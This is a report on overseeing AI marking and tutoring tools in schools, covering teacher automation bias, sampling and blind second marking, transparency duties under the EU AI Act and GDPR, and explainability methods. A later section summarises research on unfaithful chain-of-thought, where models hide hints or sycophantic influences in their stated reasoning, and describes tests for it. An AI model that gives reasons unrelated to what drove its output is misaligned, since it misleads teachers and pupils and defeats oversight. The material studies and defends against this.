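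The mechanism probably carries over to schools, since teachers, like clinicians, are trained, motivated people working within their own expertise. The percentage probably doesn't. A ligament is either torn or intact, and a surgeon may later find out which, whereas two good examiners can disagree over an essay without either being wrong. A teacher may also never learn that she passed on a bad mark, but she often knows the pupil, which might alert her to a strange result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome, all of which differ between a clinic and a classroom.

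### Teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

The most direct evidence from schools comes from a study in Greece, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which asked 1,339 working teachers each to review one piece of a pupil's work. Every piece had five answers and came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which answers were right.

Some teachers graded work with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. The others graded work with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Independently, the researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from a human colleague or from an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one.

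When the suggestion was too harsh, that distance averaged 1.39 points with the "colleague" label and 1.59 with the "AI" label, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the labels made no statistically significant difference.

Teachers were more willing to leave an unfairly low mark unchanged if they thought AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of this effect to how capable and responsible teachers thought the AI was. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers, the teachers a school might well choose to run its pilot.

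The label's effect is small compared with how much of the error teachers left in place. The harsh suggestion was three points below the fair mark, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average. They removed only about half of the error, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them. Teachers who saw the AI label removed slightly less than half. Any suggested mark seems to pull the final mark towards it, and labelling the suggestion as an AI's adds to the pull when it is low.

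The experiment is limited because it was an online survey about invented work, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and the marks did not affect real pupils. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the results cannot show how often the same teachers would have changed correct marks (the false-alarm rate).

Real marking tools do make harsh errors. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven current AI models marked up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. All seven gave lower totals on average, by between 6 points out of 100 (Haiku 4.5) and 48 points (GPT-6 Sol). Some of the gap may come from the slightly modified marking scheme the models used, and the teaching assistants may have been generous. Other tools mark too generously. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026),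 the AI marked handwritten university exams 0.68 marks higher on average than the human marker did. A school needs to know whether its own tool tends to be harsh or generous, because the Greek results suggest that its teachers will be worse at correcting harshness.

Surveys of teachers who use these tools in class are more encouraging about oversight. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 42% of teachers found the AI's feedback on assessments not useful, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading, and teachers often disregarded or adjusted its scores. This doesn't really conflict with the Greek experiment. The tool sometimes changed its point scale between submissions or deducted points for things unrelated to the task, and such faults are easier to notice than a wrong but plausible score, such as a 5 that should be an 8.

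Teachers in a pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported that pupils also scrutinised the AI's evaluations for fairness and clarity. Pupils have good reason to object to marks that are too low, the errors that teachers in Greece let through most readily, but little reason to object to marks that are too high.

None of these studies followed teachers through an ordinary term, with right and wrong marks mixed together and an independent panel to identify the errors. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examines which features of an AI's comments lead teachers to rewrite them, but rewriting a comment doesn't necessarily correct an error. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher on the Greek study as saying that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead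 of being tested". The team plans to study simple, low-cost ways to change how teachers deal with AI tools.

### Marking first

If a teacher shifts her mark towards a number on the screen, the obvious remedy is to hide the number until she has given her mark. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point that an overseer needs a judgement at least partly independent of the system she is checking.

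One university course tried this order of work for a whole semester, in the randomised field experiment reported in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026). Teaching assistants graded each assignment before those in the treatment group received an AI draft of the feedback. The experiment shows that this order can fit into real teaching, but the researchers studied whether assistants gave feedback and how good it was, not how many wrong marks the order prevents.

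A teacher who marks every essay before she sees the AI's marks saves no marking time, so the tool has to be useful in some other way, such as drafting comments or pointing out where she may have made a mistake. A school could instead ask her to mark only a random fifth of the essays before seeing the AI's marks, and use the results to estimate how far her marks shift when the AI's are visible. That would take much less time, but it would protect only the pupils in that fifth from the AI's influence on her marking.

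### Showing uncertainty

A tool could also direct the teacher to the marks that most need checking. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) says a useful grading assistant should, among other things, flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases for a person to review.

Evidence about where AI marking goes wrong suggests that no single rule will work for choosing which marks a human should check. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) used answers by about 800 high-school students to two biology questions. The AI graders agreed well with a human expert on very good and very poor answers but much less on middling ones, where a second human expert's agreement with the first did not drop. The pattern was nearly the reverse for university essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports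 that AI matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. Checking middling answers would therefore make sense for biology teachers at a school, but a history department that did the same could miss errors in the marks for its best and worst essays.

Green cites experiments in which explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions, or made them trust wrong ones, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. Both can be true, because anything that makes people follow a usually correct AI more closely will raise their average score while making them worse at catching its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues were also comparing different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*,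 could test whether explanations have these effects on teachers, because it compares no AI grade, an AI grade, and the same grade with context and a short rationale.

Less obviously, flags also signal which essays a teacher can skip. If a third of the wrong marks come with high confidence, a teacher who reads only the flagged essays will miss that third every time.

### Planted errors

A school can test whether a teacher catches wrong marks by adding some to her pile. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The Greek experiment was in effect such a test, with a single item.

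Suppose a school adds 20 essays that it knows are wrongly marked to a teacher's review pile over a term, and she corrects 12 of them. Her estimated hit rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Pooling the results for a whole department would make more sense than grading individual teachers on them. The school should also add essays that it knows are correctly marked, because otherwise a teacher who changes every mark would score well.

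Marking 20 planted essays at ten minutes each takes a teacher more than three hours, and someone has to prepare the essays. The software must also withdraw them all before marks go out, since a planted error that reaches a real pupil does the same harm as any other error. Teachers should know that the school plants essays, or the practice will feel like a trap.

Even if planted errors measure how careful people are, they may not make people more careful. People in the experiment in The Parliament Magazine didn't learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after several rounds with it. A second registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, will give some teachers a systematically harsh AI assistant, which should show how far they go along with it.

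### A second marker who can't see the first mark

In blind second marking, two markers judge the same script without seeing each other's marks, and someone reviews the script if they disagree. An AI can be one of the two markers. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) found strong correlations between GPT's marks and a human grader's, but enough discrepancies that it recommends using the AI as a "second grader" to flag inconsistencies, not as a replacement for the human.

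This arrangement avoids anchoring on the first number, and the teacher's mark stands unless there is a reason to revisit it. It requires one full round of human marking, or two if both markers are people, plus time for disputed scripts.

The number of scripts that get a second look depends on how big a gap between the teacher's mark and the AI's triggers one, and the scheme can fail if the AI tends to mark higher or lower than the teacher. A model that marks 48 points lower than the teaching assistants on average would send nearly every script for a second look. A model that marks 0.68 higher would send few if the threshold were two marks, yet it could still lift students over a grade boundary if its marks counted. The school would have to measure the average difference first and correct for it. Even then, if the teacher and the AI make the same error, such as rewarding a fluent essay with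 no substance, their marks will agree and the script won't get a second look.

### How many scripts to sample

When nobody can check everything, a school can re-mark a random sample. Suppose 5% of a tool's marks are wrong. A script drawn at random then has a 95% chance of carrying a right mark, and the chance that *n* scripts all carry right marks is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The school wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

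0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

So 59 scripts give a 95% chance of including at least one wrong mark. The sum assumes a large pile. With only 120 scripts, six of them wrong, 47 are enough. It also assumes that the person re-marking recognises every wrong mark she meets. If she recognises only 60% of them, she needs a good many more:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Scripts needed if she recognises every wrong mark | Scripts needed if she recognises 60% of them |
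|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

At ten minutes each, 59 scripts take nearly ten hours. A teacher with one class has neither that much time nor that many scripts, but ten hours is little work for an exam board or a group of schools using the same tool.

People easily read too much into such a sample. If all 59 marks are right, the school can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all marks are wrong, but an error rate of 4% across 10,000 scripts would still give 400 pupils the wrong mark. If one of the 59 is wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. The sample also leaves most errors uncorrected. If 50 of 1,000 scripts have wrong marks, about 47 of them will fall outside the sample.

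A sample also reveals little about small groups. If one pupil in ten writes in a second language, the 59 will include about six such pupils, enough to reveal only a gross bias against them. The same problem applies to scripts near a grade boundary, where the Claude Code study points out that disagreement between AI and human markers matters most. A school that worries about either group should sample it separately.

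A count of wrong marks also won't reveal a small, consistent bias. If the school treats any mark within two points as acceptable, a tool that marks every script 0.68 points too high passes with no wrong marks. The person re-marking should record the size and direction of every difference, which requires no extra re-marking, and the average will show the bias.

### Time, and work that people can bear

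Protected time is time the school sets aside only for checking. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with subject expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases.

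More time would surely have helped them, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. Each Greek teacher had only one exercise to check, with the right answers already listed, and still left about half of the error in place. Some may have hurried through the survey, but it is hard to blame their workload.

Overseers also need to find the work tolerable, as well as have time for it. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Among other duties, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised chats a week between the course's 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They called the work "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". One tutor objected less to the hours than to spending them "for the wrong reasons", when the job was supposed to be about helping students.

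In week nine the researchers made six changes to the system:

- **A filter** let tutors choose which chats to review, for example by length. Most of them valued it, and it made the work less monotonous.
- **A page for sharing chats** with other tutors gave them a sense of community. It also seems to have made them notice how cut off they were from the students.
- **A save button** let them put a chat aside, which one tutor used to get advice on difficult cases.
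- **An inbox** gave them comments on their own feedback. One tutor liked this but wanted it more often and faster.
- **A messaging tool** let them write to students directly about the assistant's mistakes. Some found this the clearest way to have an effect, although one tutor used it to address the AI instead.
- **A revision of the assistant's instructions**, based on the tutors' earlier feedback, told it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints.

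After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But seven rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less so, and ratings of how tolerable the work was fell slightly, perhaps because the end of term was near. With so few tutors and no comparison group, none of this is firm evidence. The study measured how tutors experienced checking but didn't count how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it doesn't show what makes checking accurate.

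A tutor who chooses interesting chats to review will be less bored, but the dull chats may contain just as many mistakes, and the ones she picks are not a random sample of what students see. A reasonable compromise would be to assign a few chats at random and let the tutor choose the rest.

After all six changes, the tutors' main complaint was still that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. They had good reason to complain, because the team used their feedback to revise the assistant only once in three months. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't fix this. Overseers need to see their corrections change what the system does next, and only the people who run the system can arrange that.

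## Transparency: what must be shown, to whom, and whether a result can be explained

An overseer needs information as well as time, and a pupil who thinks a result is wrong needs information too. Companies often call a product transparent without specifying what information they give or who gets it. A product can have a good notice and careful labels but poor documentation and no explanation of its results.

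### One maths program, four kinds of transparency

Suppose a school buys an adaptive maths program for its twelve-year-olds. It estimates how well each pupil has mastered each skill, picks the pupil's next exercise, and uses a language model to write worked examples. One pupil has been given exercises on adding fractions for three weeks, while her friends have moved on to percentages.

When she logs in, a banner tells her that AI chooses her exercises. This is a notice, and a decent one. Each worked example also carries a label that AI wrote it, with a hidden version that other software can read. (The AI Act's Article 50, which the European Commission lists as applying from 2 August 2026, requires some notices and machine-readable marks.)

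The company has given the school forty pages of documentation. In tests on 20,000 pupils, the program correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a pupil would get the next exercise right. There is no separate figure for pupils who, like her, read in a second language.

A pupil clicks "Why this exercise?" and reads "Based on your personal learning profile." That would be true of any pupil and any exercise, so it doesn't explain why she was given this one.

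A rival product with the opposite faults might show her that she got three of the last four questions on common denominators wrong, and offer her a short test to move on. But if the company had never checked its estimates against what pupils can really do, the estimate might be wrong even though it was clearly explained.

A notice or label costs little because the company can show every pupil the same words. Documentation costs more because the company has to run tests. An explanation is the hardest to add late because it depends on whether anyone can trace how the system reached a result, which the company largely determines when it chooses the model.

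### Who needs to know what

| | What they need | In the maths program |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | To know that AI is involved, why she got this result and how to challenge it | "You missed three of the last four questions on common denominators. Take this test to move on." |
| Parent | To know what data the program collects, what depends on the results and whom to ask | A page explaining that the program records answers and response times, and that a teacher decides which set a child joins |
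| Teacher | The evidence behind an estimate, and the cases where it is often wrong | The answers behind the estimate, with a warning if there are fewer than five |
| School | Test results before it buys, including results for pupils like its own | Error rates by age and first language, and advance warning of updates |
| Regulator | Enough to test the company's claims independently | Logs, test data, technical documents and access to the system |

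Different groups should get different information, because a pupil given the regulator's file would struggle to find the one sentence they need. The technical standard IEEE 7001 likewise sets separate transparency levels for different groups.

Explanations for parents are easy to neglect. In its guidelines for teachers, the European Commission points out that digital learning tools can record mouse clicks, key presses and the timing of each action, and that someone can combine these into a record of a pupil's online behaviour. If a maths program also uses how long a pupil hesitates, telling her parents only about her wrong answers is misleading.

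Regulators can demand far more from AI companies than schools can. The AI Act's July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and lets the office inspect their premises and records. A school has only the documentation and whatever its contract entitles it to request.

### What the provider must document

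The AI Act's main rule on documentation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply clear and complete instructions for use. Among other things, they must give:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, including how the provider measured it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy, or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
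- the oversight measures, including those that help the school interpret the output;
- the maintenance the system needs, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

How a provider measures accuracy affects how useful the figure is to a school. If pupils get 80% of their exercises right, a program that predicted "right" every time would be 80% accurate, so the maths program's 82% would be only slightly better. The school would learn more from knowing what share of the pupils kept on a topic had already mastered it.

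Some of the most useful items are qualified. The provider must report performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe the system's technical ability to help explain its output "where applicable". A figure for second-language readers seems clearly appropriate for a program full of word problems, but a company that doesn't have one may argue that it isn't.

A school could also owe a pupil an explanation that the provider was not clearly obliged to make possible. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output, and ties the appropriate degree to duties in one section of the Act. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, falls in a later chapter. A broad reading of "interpret" would oblige the provider to make such explanations possible, but until a court adopts that reading, a school should write the obligation into its contract.

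The provider may not have the information either. Punzi and colleagues explain that a company building on someone else's general-purpose model is entitled to only high-level documentation of that model, while the fuller technical account is for the AI Office and national authorities. Their toolkit for recruitment software turns the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, some of which a company using a closed model will struggle to answer. The company can still test the model from outside, for example by deleting one item from a CV and checking whether the score changes. With an open model, it can also analyse the internal calculations. The Act expects the companies to agree in writing what information they will share.

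Article 13 takes effect in December 2027, along with the oversight duties. A system already on the market by then has to comply only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many used in state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### A refused phone contract

EU law gives people two routes to an explanation. The older, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, lets a person ask whoever controls her data whether they are making automated decisions about her. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where a decision is solely automated and significant. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA judgment treated a credit score as a decision in some cases but left open how much a person could find out about it.

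In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

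The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and why it produced that result, because the GDPR lets people contest such decisions and she could hardly contest one she didn't understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would therefore not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

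An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the year around her own so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. Its standard is easier for an ordinary person to use, but it makes a false explanation harder to detect, and CK had already received one that didn't fit the facts. The main protection is that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet must therefore explain the difference between the equal weighting it described and the result it produced. CK can separately ask for the data and the credit profile.

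Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

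A pupil will ask the school for an explanation, but the supplier holds the secret information behind the result. The school's contract should therefore oblige the supplier to give that information to an authority when required. The process can also be too slow for a pupil who needs a corrected mark for a university place. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, in February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so the case then went back to Vienna.

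### Decisions that a person takes with AI

If a teacher actually reviews the tool's mark and decides for herself, the decision is no longer solely automated and the GDPR right may no longer apply. The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* is wider because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it matters only when the GDPR right is missing.

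Article 86 also requires less detail about the machine. A school might explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision by writing, "The tool proposed 12. Your teacher read the essay and agreed, because it offers little evidence and ignores the opposing view." This seems a reasonable answer under Article 86, but it doesn't tell the pupil why the tool proposed 12.

Both rights are limited to significant decisions, so the pupil who is stuck on fractions probably has neither, unless the program's estimate also decides something larger, such as which maths set she joins for the year. For now, Article 86 has no effect in schools. According to Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Article can formally apply, but no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

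### An estimate that anyone can recalculate

The law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and some systems make this easy. Bayesian knowledge tracing is an established method of estimating whether a pupil has mastered a skill. It assumes that at any moment she either can add fractions or can't, and it tracks the probability that she can. For each skill it uses four numbers:

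- **Prior (0.40):** the probability that she had mastered the skill before the first question.
- **Slip (0.10):** the chance that a pupil who has mastered it answers wrongly anyway.
- **Guess (0.20):** the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it answers correctly.
- **Learning (0.15):** the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it does so after a question, before the next one.

Suppose she answers the first question correctly. She may have mastered the skill and avoided a slip, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Or she may have guessed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Correct answers therefore have a total probability of 0.48, and the share that comes from mastery is

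0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The program then allows for learning. There is still a 0.25 chance that she hadn't mastered the skill, and 15% of that moves across:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875, or about 0.79.

If she answers wrongly, either she has mastered the skill and slipped (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04), or she hasn't mastered it and didn't guess right (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). The estimate falls to

0.04 / 0.52 = 0.077, or about 0.08,

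and after the learning step it is 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.15 = 0.215, or about 0.22.

In general, with *p* for the current estimate, *s* for slip, *g* for guess and *t* for learning:

- after a correct answer, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*];
- after a wrong answer, *q* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)];
- after the learning step, the new estimate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*.

The program repeats this after every question, starting each time from the latest estimate. After two questions the possibilities are:

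| First answer | Second answer | Estimated mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.95 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.62 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.18 |

If pupils move on to percentages at 0.95, the program can show a pupil with one right and one wrong answer why she hasn't moved on: "You got the second question wrong. With two right answers you would have moved on." This explanation is short enough for her to understand, and it describes the real calculation. It is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

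Her teacher can also see which parts of the model are doubtful. After one wrong answer, nearly two-thirds of the 0.22 comes from the assumption that pupils learn as they go, rather than from anything this pupil did. The slip rate is also doubtful, because a pupil who reads in a second language may misread a word problem even though she can add fractions well. If her true slip rate were 0.30, the estimate after the same wrong answer would be 0.32, so the standard setting would underestimate what she knows.

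A readable model can still be unfair or inaccurate. Different combinations of the four numbers can fit the same pupils' answers almost equally well, so nobody should take "slip" as a direct measurement of carelessness. But her teacher can find the number she disagrees with and ask the company to change it.

### Models without a readable rule

Neural knowledge tracing does the same job with a neural network, which learns from many pupils' records how to predict the next answer. A typical version reads a pupil's history one exercise at a time and keeps a running summary of perhaps 200 numbers. It uses this summary to calculate the probability that she will get each possible next exercise right.

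The network can pick up patterns that the simpler method misses, such as trouble with fractions tending to follow trouble with division. But none of the 200 numbers stands for slipping or guessing, or even for fractions. Even if the company printed out every calculation, the pupil would have only the sort of complex formula that the Court said was not an explanation. A school might reasonably accept this for choosing the next exercise, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. If the estimate decides her maths set, the network would have to be much more accurate to justify giving up a model that her teacher can check.

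A language model that marks essays is even harder to explain. It splits the essay and the marking scheme into small pieces of text, processes them using what may be billions of learned numbers, and generates its output one piece at a time. It produces both the mark "12" and the comment "The argument lacks evidence" in this way.

The reasons a marking tool writes can affect the mark only if it writes them first, and even then the mark may not depend on them. If it writes the mark first, the same underlying calculation may still have shaped both. A school can ask its supplier which order the tool uses, and the supplier should be able to answer immediately.

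### Dividing up the credit

When nobody can interpret a model directly, a provider can add a method that explains its results from outside. One such method, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the result. For example, an early-warning system might put the usual risk of dropping out at 20% but one pupil's risk at 60%. The screen would show that low attendance added 20 points and late homework added another 20.

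Her teacher will probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that better attendance would bring the risk down to 40%. Suppose the system raises the risk to 60% if attendance is low *or* homework is late, and adds nothing more if both are true. Better attendance alone would then leave her at 60%, because her homework would still be late.

The +20 figures are still correct under Shapley values, a common method that adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the increases. Whichever of the two inputs comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 20. Another reasonable method removes one input at a time from the full set. Removing either input alone doesn't change the prediction, so each gets zero. Two sound methods therefore give the teacher different figures for the same prediction.

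Correlated inputs, such as attendance and homework, make this problem common. Even a perfect attribution would describe only the system and would not show whether better attendance would keep the pupil in school.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. For the pupil at risk, the explanation would be that the figure falls to 20% if her attendance is good *and* her homework is on time, which is far more useful than two scores of +20. Counterfactuals suit people who want to contest a decision or do better next time, and a provider can find them by testing a closed model from outside.

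A result usually has many counterfactual explanations, and the one with the smallest change may be the worst advice. Suppose an essay that got 12 would get 13 if the pupil replaced "but" with "however" five times, or if she added a paragraph of evidence. Both statements about the tool are true, but a program that reports the smallest change would teach her to swap words.

A counterfactual that is useless to a pupil can be very important to a regulator. If her essay's mark changes to 14 when her file lists a different first language, she cannot act on that, but the regulator has strong evidence of discrimination.

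A tool that uses a language model may give the same essay different marks on different runs. If an unchanged essay gets anything from 11 to 13, a rise from 12 to 13 after an edit is little evidence that the edit raised the mark. To check, the provider has to run both versions many times and compare the average marks.

### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is one it writes itself. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

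In the usual test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

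Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Across 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's training method and developer predicted this rate better than its size did.

Even the best model failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten. The models were least likely to acknowledge some of the influences that should worry schools most. When the hint invited sycophancy, where a model goes along with a suggested answer, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. If a teacher typed "this is one of my weaker pupils" above an essay, the comment might similarly lower the mark, even though the explanation given was poor organisation.

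School products often show only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of these influences in roughly 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, pupils see the less informative text, so a provider that can see the working should at least check it for such influences.

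These percentages shouldn't be applied to marking, because the questions were multiple-choice and different automatic methods of judging the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But Young also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

Evidence on when a model's written reasoning is faithful is mixed. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several studies suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, while another found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, a tool's reasons deserve less trust when it could have marked an essay without writing them than when it needed them to solve a hard problem.

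### Tests that a provider can run

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four older tests of written reasoning, which would adapt easily to essays:

- **Early answering:** ask for the mark with no reasoning. If it is still 12, the reasoning may have made no difference.
- **Adding mistakes:** insert a false step, such as "the essay cites no evidence", and let the tool continue from there. If the mark really depends on the reasoning, it should usually change.
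- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The mark should stay the same.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the mark survives, the tool didn't need the reasoning.

*Position* (2026) describes another approach, which is to change the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If a tool's stated reason for giving an essay 12 is that it ignores the opposing view, the provider can add a competent paragraph on that view and have the tool mark the essay again. If the mark stays at 12 over repeated runs, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

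The paper also proposes training models to pass such tests. This could make the reasons they give more reliable, but a model trained on one set of changes might still give misleading reasons for others. The provider should use some types of change only for testing.

A provider could run any of these tests on a few hundred essays and publish the results in its documentation. A result such as "We changed the stated reason in 300 essays, and the mark moved as expected in 190" would be more useful to a school than a promise that the AI explains its marks.

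### Do explanations help people judge?

An explanation should make a teacher more likely to accept a correct mark and less likely to accept a wrong one. If she becomes more likely to accept both, the explanation has only raised her trust. Few studies have tested this with teachers, and the evidence from other settings, described earlier, is mixed.

Better overall performance can hide the problem. Take the reviewer from before, who checked 1,000 marks, 80 of them wrong. Suppose fluent explanations make her more trusting, so that she catches only 45% of the wrong marks, down from 60%, and changes only 2% of the right ones, down from 5%. She now corrects 36 wrong marks and spoils about 18 right ones:

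| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's errors that she misses | 32 | 44 |
| Right marks that she spoils | 46 | 18 |
| Wrong marks afterwards | 78 | 62 |

With the explanations, overall accuracy improves and fewer pupils end up with a wrong mark. But the reviewer has become worse at catching the tool's errors, which is the job the school gave her. If those errors mostly affect pupils who write in a second language, those pupils are worse off. A trial therefore needs to report separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

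Pupils are probably less able than teachers to spot errors in an explanation. Someone who is still learning to add fractions can't easily spot a false step in a confidently worded worked example. Length isn't a good guide to quality either, since in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

People can make better use of reasons they can check themselves. If a grading tool gives the reason "The essay never mentions the opposing view," the teacher can check the essay in a minute or two to see whether that is true, whereas "The argument lacks sophistication" gives her nothing specific to look for. A checkable reason can help even if it played no part in the tool's calculation, because she can adopt it as her own reason for the mark or reject it.

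Explaining each mark can't protect anyone against hidden bias. A tool might mark down second-language writers and give "weak structure" as the reason every time. Many essays do have a weak structure, so each explanation would look fair when the teacher checked it. Only tests across many essays, such as changing the pupil's stated first language and comparing the marks, would expose the pattern.

Providers can avoid some of this by having the language model do less. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a problem into code and ordinary software runs the code to get the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produced the result. The method doesn't work for open-ended tasks that nobody can translate into code, including most essays, but a marking tool can use part of the idea. The model rates the essay from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria, quoting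 a passage for each rating, and a simple program adds up the ratings: 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12. The pupil can see how the total was calculated and that one more point for evidence would have made it 13. It's still uncertain why the model gave her a 2 for evidence, but her teacher now has a single rating and passage to check.

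## Which educational uses EU law covers

Most of the AI Act's duties on oversight, documentation and explanation apply only to high-risk systems, and much school software isn't high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so two products could run on the same code and only one be high-risk.

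The most detailed guide to which uses count as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published this draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so yet, since Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the text a draft on 12 November. Some of the answers below could therefore change. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from it.

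### Four uses on a closed list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Education is point 3, and it has four entries:

| Use | Examples inside | Examples outside |
|---|---|---|
| Admission: who gets into an institution or programme, or which one they go to | Software that scores university applications or assigns children to schools | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
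| Evaluation of learning | A tool that proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | A pronunciation app that gives feedback only to the learner |
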